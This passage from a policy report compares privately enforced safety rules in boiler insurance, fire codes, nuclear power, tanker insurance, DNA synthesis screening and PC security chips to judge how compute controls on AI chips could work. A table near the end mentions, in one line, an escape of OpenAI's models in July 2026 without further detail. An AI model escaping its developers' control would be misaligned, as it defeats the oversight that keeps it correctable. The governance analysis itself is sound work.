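| Cyber Essentials | Loss of some government contracts | Review of answers, with tests at the higher level | Little | 92 percent fewer claims, without correction for selection |
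| Chip-card liability shift | Cost of counterfeit fraud | Automatic, in each transaction record | Little | About nine times as many merchant locations in under four years. Less counterfeit fraud, more online fraud |
| PCI DSS | Fines passed on by banks | Yearly audits of the largest merchants | Lawsuits and a few state laws | Between 28 and 55 percent still fully compliant at interim checks |
| White House AI commitments | None | None | Possible future regulation | Public evidence for 53 percent of what companies promised. No comparison group |

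## Case histories of privately enforced safety rules

Researchers could measure the effect of the card networks' liability shift because Visa counted the terminals. Many other private safety rules are older or less public, and nobody has compared the firms that followed them with similar firms that didn't. Their histories still show that a private rule's force depends on who checks compliance, what firms lose by refusing, and whether a law already backs the rule.

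Case histories can't show how often private safety rules work. Trout observes that both sides of the argument over insurance have mostly collected examples, and successes are easier to collect because the institutions still exist. The effect of private rules is also hard to separate from that of lawsuits and new laws, since an accident that frightens an industry into inspecting itself usually brings those too.

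The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill held up the nuclear industry as a model of self-policing, but also described two cases where self-policing failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which its chairman ended in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed." American power companies fought off regulation of coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

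### Steam boilers and fire

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Many factory owners called the explosions acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

English manufacturers began inspecting boilers after a disastrous explosion in 1854, and in 1859 an English company started selling insurance with the inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866 and required customers to let its engineers examine their boilers. In one February soon afterward, the engineers examined 332 boilers on 180 visits, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

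In the early years of boiler insurance, a factory with two boilers could buy $4,000 of cover for only about $40 a year. By about 1916, insurers spent roughly half of all premiums on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, an AI insurer that spent the same share would have $15 million to $25 million a year to examine a developer with a $500 million policy.

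In 1915 the boiler inspectors reported 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them, about one in eight, as dangerous. All the defects were things an engineer could see or measure, such as a cracked plate or a jammed safety valve. Owners had good reason to fix them, because an explosion would wreck their own factories.

An owner who refused inspection lost the policy and had to pay for any explosion, but could legally keep the boiler running. The share of boilers that insurers covered is unclear. They mostly didn't cover locomotives, which exploded often and sometimes destroyed tracks and nearby buildings. Fitch reports that explosions fell noticeably after a federal agency took control of locomotive design and inspection. He had only a year or two of figures, but they suggest that the law reached owners whom insurers had not.

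Insurance didn't prevent every factory disaster. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. After another explosion in 1906, a five-person board drafted short rules on pressure limits and parts, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a full code in 1914, over the objections of some boiler makers and railroad managers (ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*). Engineers from the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) helped write it, and more than 100 countries now use it, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014). The law came about 40 years after the first American inspections and drew on what the inspectors had learned.

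Fire insurers went further and wrote rules for whole cities. They paid for Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which the electrical inspector William Merrill founded in 1894 to test products for fire risk. In 1896 the insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes safety codes for buildings. A manufacturer that wants the UL label submits a sample for testing and lets UL's inspectors visit its factory. The law in most places doesn't require the label, but many retailers and building inspectors reject products without it.

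The association's codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. According to CSIS, governments nearly always do, partly because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces its code and set prices accordingly, which makes insurance more expensive for voters in a town that ignores the code.

Products without a UL safety label kept selling where the law allowed it. In New York City, cheap electric bicycles with untested batteries caused a series of deadly fires. Delivery workers who needed a cheap bicycle had little reason to pay more for a certified one, even though a fire would also endanger their neighbors. In 2023 the city required electric bicycles sold there to be certified to UL's standards.

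### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they believed another accident at any plant would threaten all of them.

INPO requires more than the law does. Its standards cover maintenance, training, management and staff attitudes, and it discourages plants from treating them as a checklist. When the oil spill commission studied INPO in 2010, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks on site and up to two more weeks on the report. Many of the inspectors worked at other companies' plants, so they knew where problems tend to go unnoticed.

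Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a closed meeting once a year, INPO's president read every grade aloud to the heads of all the companies. Executives whose plants had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but no plant had received one since the 1980s.

Better grades also lower the companies' premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual insurer that covers their plants against damage. In 2010 NEIL's staff could only look at the grades in INPO's office. Members have since told INPO to give NEIL copies of its full reports, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published that report with a chapter by INPO.

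A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would probably discuss ending its cover. The company would struggle to find another insurer, because NEIL covers nearly all American nuclear plants (Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024)). No company has ever tried to leave INPO, whose 22 members include every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States.

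Federal law backed this private enforcement from the start. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring property insurance at every reactor site, and it now sets the minimum at $1.06 billion. A company that lost its NEIL policy would therefore have trouble keeping its license. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also requires reactor owners to buy liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers sells $500 million of this coverage per site, and the owners of all operating reactors share the cost of damage above that.

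INPO's best-known success also depended on the regulator. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some operators slept on the job. For over two years INPO wrote letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several executives lost their jobs.

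American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They now typically produce more than 93 percent of their maximum possible output, and unplanned shutdowns are rare. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also became stricter after 1979 and operators gained decades of experience. Every plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial, and outsiders can't judge because the grades and reports are secret.

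AI developers could afford an organization like INPO, which has a budget of about $110 million a year, or $5 million per member, and a staff of about 375 that includes people on loan from the industry. But a company insuring a data center's property would have less reason to protect the public than NEIL does. NEIL insures the nuclear plant itself, and an accident that endangers the neighbors usually ruins the reactor too. A cyberattack run from a data center can harm other people without damaging the insured chips.

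### Oil tankers

An international convention requires tanker owners to carry liability insurance for oil spills, and nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without it. In 2012, a group of mutual insurers based in London provided this cover for about 95 percent of the world's tankers, according to InsureReinsure, an insurance law site.

On July 1, 2012, the European Union barred its insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil, as part of a campaign to stop Iran's nuclear program. A shipowner had to refuse Iranian oil or lose normal cover. The insurers could enforce this by refusing claims, and few owners wanted to risk an uninsured spill.

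The private rule worked quickly. *Oil production slumps as sanctions tighten in Iran* (MEED, 2012) reports that Iran's exports slumped. Japan's imports of Iranian oil in July were 52.5 percent lower than a year earlier, and South Korea's were 42 percent lower, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

But this wasn't really a private rule, because the insurers had covered Iranian cargoes until the law stopped them. One of them, West of England, told its members that carrying Iranian oil would trigger an exclusion in their policies even if the voyage was legal for the shipowner (West P&I's *Iran Sanctions*). It also advised owners who wanted to continue to look for an insurer outside the EU's reach, which suggests it wasn't trying to stop the trade.

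The slump also had causes other than the insurance ban. The EU, which had bought 18 percent of Iran's crude exports, stopped buying them on the same day. American sanctions had already led most Asian buyers to cut their purchases by a tenth or more (Business Insurance's *Oil market shrugs at imminent Iran tanker insurance ban*). Japan's imports fell a further 23 percent between June and July, which fits the timing of the insurance ban, but one month's figures for one country are weak evidence.

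Buyers soon found ways around the ban:

- Japan's government offered guarantees of up to $7.6 billion per tanker, close to normal cover (Mondaq's *EU Sanctions Against Iran*).
- China had Iran deliver the oil in its own tankers, which made insurance Iran's problem. By August it was ordering the full amount in its contracts again.
- South Korea said it would stop importing Iranian oil, then asked for deliveries on Iranian tankers too.
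- India let state insurers offer $50 million per ship, which Indian shipowners considered inadequate.

By November, some shipowners were using new and untested insurers, and governments worried that they would have to pay for a spill themselves (Reuters' *Iran oil liability fears grow as insurance ban bit* (2012)). Russia went further after Western countries restricted insurance for its oil in December 2022, relying increasingly on a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure insurers.

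The tanker case shows how a government could use insurers to control AI compute. If the law required every large data center to carry liability insurance and barred insurers from covering certain customers, a handful of insurers could enforce the rule quickly. Without such a law, a data center that loses its liability policy can keep operating unless a lender or customer requires the insurance. A government that wanted the data center to stay open could also insure it, as Japan did for tankers.

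### DNA synthesis

Biologists order custom DNA online, much as AI developers rent chips, and a company makes the sequence and mails it. Most orders are harmless, but someone could order the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to his home.

In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders. Members compare each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity and institution. If a sequence matches, an expert looks at it and asks the customer what it is for. Cloud companies would have to do much the same to keep out dangerous customers, though they can usually see only who the customer is and not what the customer is computing.

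The rules could easily have been weaker. In 2009 two of the largest mail-order DNA companies proposed a cheaper screening method that didn't use human experts. According to Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar who worked with the industry, they backed down after criticism, partly because big drug companies cared about their suppliers' reputations. This is a rare example of business customers supporting a control that protects outsiders. The drug companies also had a selfish reason, since a bioterrorist attack using mail-order DNA would have hurt everyone in biotechnology.

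Each consortium member checks its own orders, and no outsider routinely tests how well it does this. If one member refuses a customer, the customer can try another company, and a company that leaves the consortium can keep selling DNA, so neither loses much.

The consortium has said that its members hold about 80 percent of the market. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but the companies that hold the other fifth may not screen at all. Those companies save money because they don't need experts to review false alarms, and the saving matters more as the price of DNA keeps falling. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA, which bypasses the sellers' checks just as owning chips bypasses a cloud company's.

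Membership doesn't guarantee that a company checks orders well, either. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The industry's defenders answered that the buyer was a genuine research organization, which a company might reasonably trust. Even so, the test shows why the number of members is a poor measure of how hard the system is to fool. No one seems to have run a comparable test of cloud companies, in which researchers pose as a suspicious customer and count how many companies will rent them chips.

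Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all sellers to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Both proposals still need legislators' approval.

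DNA synthesis companies that already screen orders have supported mandatory rules, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen. Cloud companies with strict customer checks might come to support a law for the same reason. But no one has a list of dangerous computations for cloud companies to check against, whereas DNA companies could use lists of dangerous organisms that governments had already published and treat a match as at least a warning.

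### Security chips in personal computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, or part of a larger one, that stores secret keys and records which software a computer loads when it starts. It can sign that record, so it does for a personal computer roughly what attestation does for an AI chip.

A group that included IBM, Intel and Microsoft began work on the idea in 1999, and computers with TPMs went on sale in the early 2000s. For years most owners got little from them. From 2007, some business versions of Windows used the TPM to protect encrypted disks, but many computers shipped with it switched off. Critics warned that software and film companies would use TPMs to control what people could do with their own computers, and critics now give similar warnings about kill switches in AI chips.

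From July 2016, Microsoft required nearly all new Windows 10 computers to come with a recent version of the TPM, switched on. In October 2021 it released Windows 11, which officially requires one. The installer checks for the TPM, so Microsoft doesn't need inspectors.

A computer maker that refused could not sell machines with the current version of Windows, and very few could afford to lose those sales. Owners of older computers could stay on Windows 10, but Microsoft ended normal support for it in October 2025. After that, they could get security updates only by paying or enrolling, and only for a limited time.

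When Windows 11 came out, only about half of the business computers in a large survey by the software company Lansweeper passed the TPM test. Many of the others had a TPM that their owners only had to turn on in the settings. By the time support for Windows 10 ended, Windows 11 had become the most common version, but around 40 percent of Windows computers still ran Windows 10. The TPM requirement wasn't the only obstacle, because Windows 11 also rejects many older processors. Some owners used simple tricks to install Windows 11 anyway.

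No law made ordinary buyers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The US Defense Department had required TPMs in its new computers since 2007, but that affected only a small part of the market. The TPM is therefore the clearest example of a private company, Microsoft, turning a dormant security feature into a standard one. This took about 20 years, and for most of that time Microsoft had no strong requirement. The earlier years of shipping TPMs helped a great deal once it did, because millions of machines could already meet the requirement.

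Nvidia could copy these steps because owners of its data center chips depend on its drivers and other software, and few could switch to another supplier. It could announce that future versions of this software would require attestation to be switched on, first on new chips and later on old ones, though owners would complain.

Microsoft's requirement was easier to accept than compute controls, however, because the TPM mainly protects the owner from thieves and hackers, and Windows 11 doesn't make the owner prove anything to a regulator. An owner who gets around the requirement mostly puts their own data at risk. Video games offer a closer match to compute controls. Since November 2025, *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* has required a TPM on personal computers and used signed evidence from it to keep out cheaters. The game's publisher has a commercial reason to check owners, because honest players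 leave games full of cheaters. Cloud companies lack this incentive, because their honest customers don't leave when a criminal rents chips in the same data center.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, is the most systematic comparison of such cases for AI. It examines American security rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards and government contractors for lessons on how to get AI developers to protect their models. That goal is narrower than compute controls in general, but it involves many of the same companies.

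They identify four things that a system of rules needs: an organization with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Systems that lacked one of these had more gaps in security.

After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the electricity industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't follow them, and the body couldn't force them to. It asked Congress for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Like INPO, the body had power companies as members, and one company's mistake could hurt the rest. But unlike INPO, it had no insurer like NEIL threatening to end a member's insurance, and no licensing regulator to back its standards.

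Mitch and colleagues also found that companies often describe their security too favorably when nobody checks. The Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors visited a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive data poorly. Audits of health companies found widespread failures too. There is the same reason to doubt a cloud company's signed statement about its customers.

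The RAND study compares four options for AI:

| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards with penalties | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies' own choices, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

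These ratings are the researchers' judgment. They had too little data on actual security to say which existing system works best, and they spoke to few current employees of AI developers. Their cases still make the bottom two rows plausible. An industry body has to keep its standards lenient enough for companies to join, and a company that stays out risks little beyond its reputation.

Legal requirements can also weaken or lapse, according to the study. The number of health privacy investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose, and Congress let the security rules for chemical plants expire in 2023. Private enforcement can continue after a law expires if someone still profits from it, as boiler insurers do from inspections.

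### The conditions that successes share

No single condition was present in every successful case. Microsoft succeeded without a disaster or a law, and the tanker ban succeeded without a private motive. But the cases have enough in common to compare with AI compute.

| Condition | Where it held | Does AI compute meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer gains from the rule | Boiler insurers, the nuclear mutual, Microsoft | For theft of chips, data and model weights. Rarely for harm to outsiders |
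| Refusing costs more than complying | Nuclear plants, Windows computers, tankers in the first months | Only if Nvidia or a government does the refusing. A customer can replace most insurers and cloud companies |
| The checker can see what matters | Boilers, reactors, TPMs | For a chip's identity, its software and its rough location. Not for the purpose of a job |
| Nearly everyone is covered | Nuclear plants | Possible among the few leading developers. Not among cloud companies |
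| A disaster has frightened the industry | Boilers, nuclear plants | Not yet. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 did little lasting damage |
| A law stands behind the private rule | Nuclear plants, tankers, fire codes | For large customers from embargoed countries. Not for dangerous customers from anywhere else |

Attestation comes closest to meeting the conditions that the TPM met. The feature has shipped, software can check it, Nvidia alone could require it almost everywhere, and buyers get some protection in return. Nvidia would still need a reason to require it. Microsoft wanted fewer hacked computers because customers blamed Windows for them, but few people blame Nvidia for what customers do with its chips.

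Know-your-customer checks for safety purposes meet almost none of the conditions. They resemble DNA screening, but cloud computing has more sellers, no agreed list of what to look for and no consortium. DNA companies extended screening to most of their market without a law, so cloud companies could probably agree on a basic check of who their customers are. A criminal would then have to find a seller that hadn't joined, and DNA buyers can still find one 17 years after the DNA consortium began.

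An organization like INPO would suit the leading AI developers better than cloud companies, because the developers are few, have the money, and could each suffer from another's accident. But AI developers have not had an accident like the reactor meltdown that came just before INPO's founding, and they don't need a federal license to operate, as INPO's founders did.
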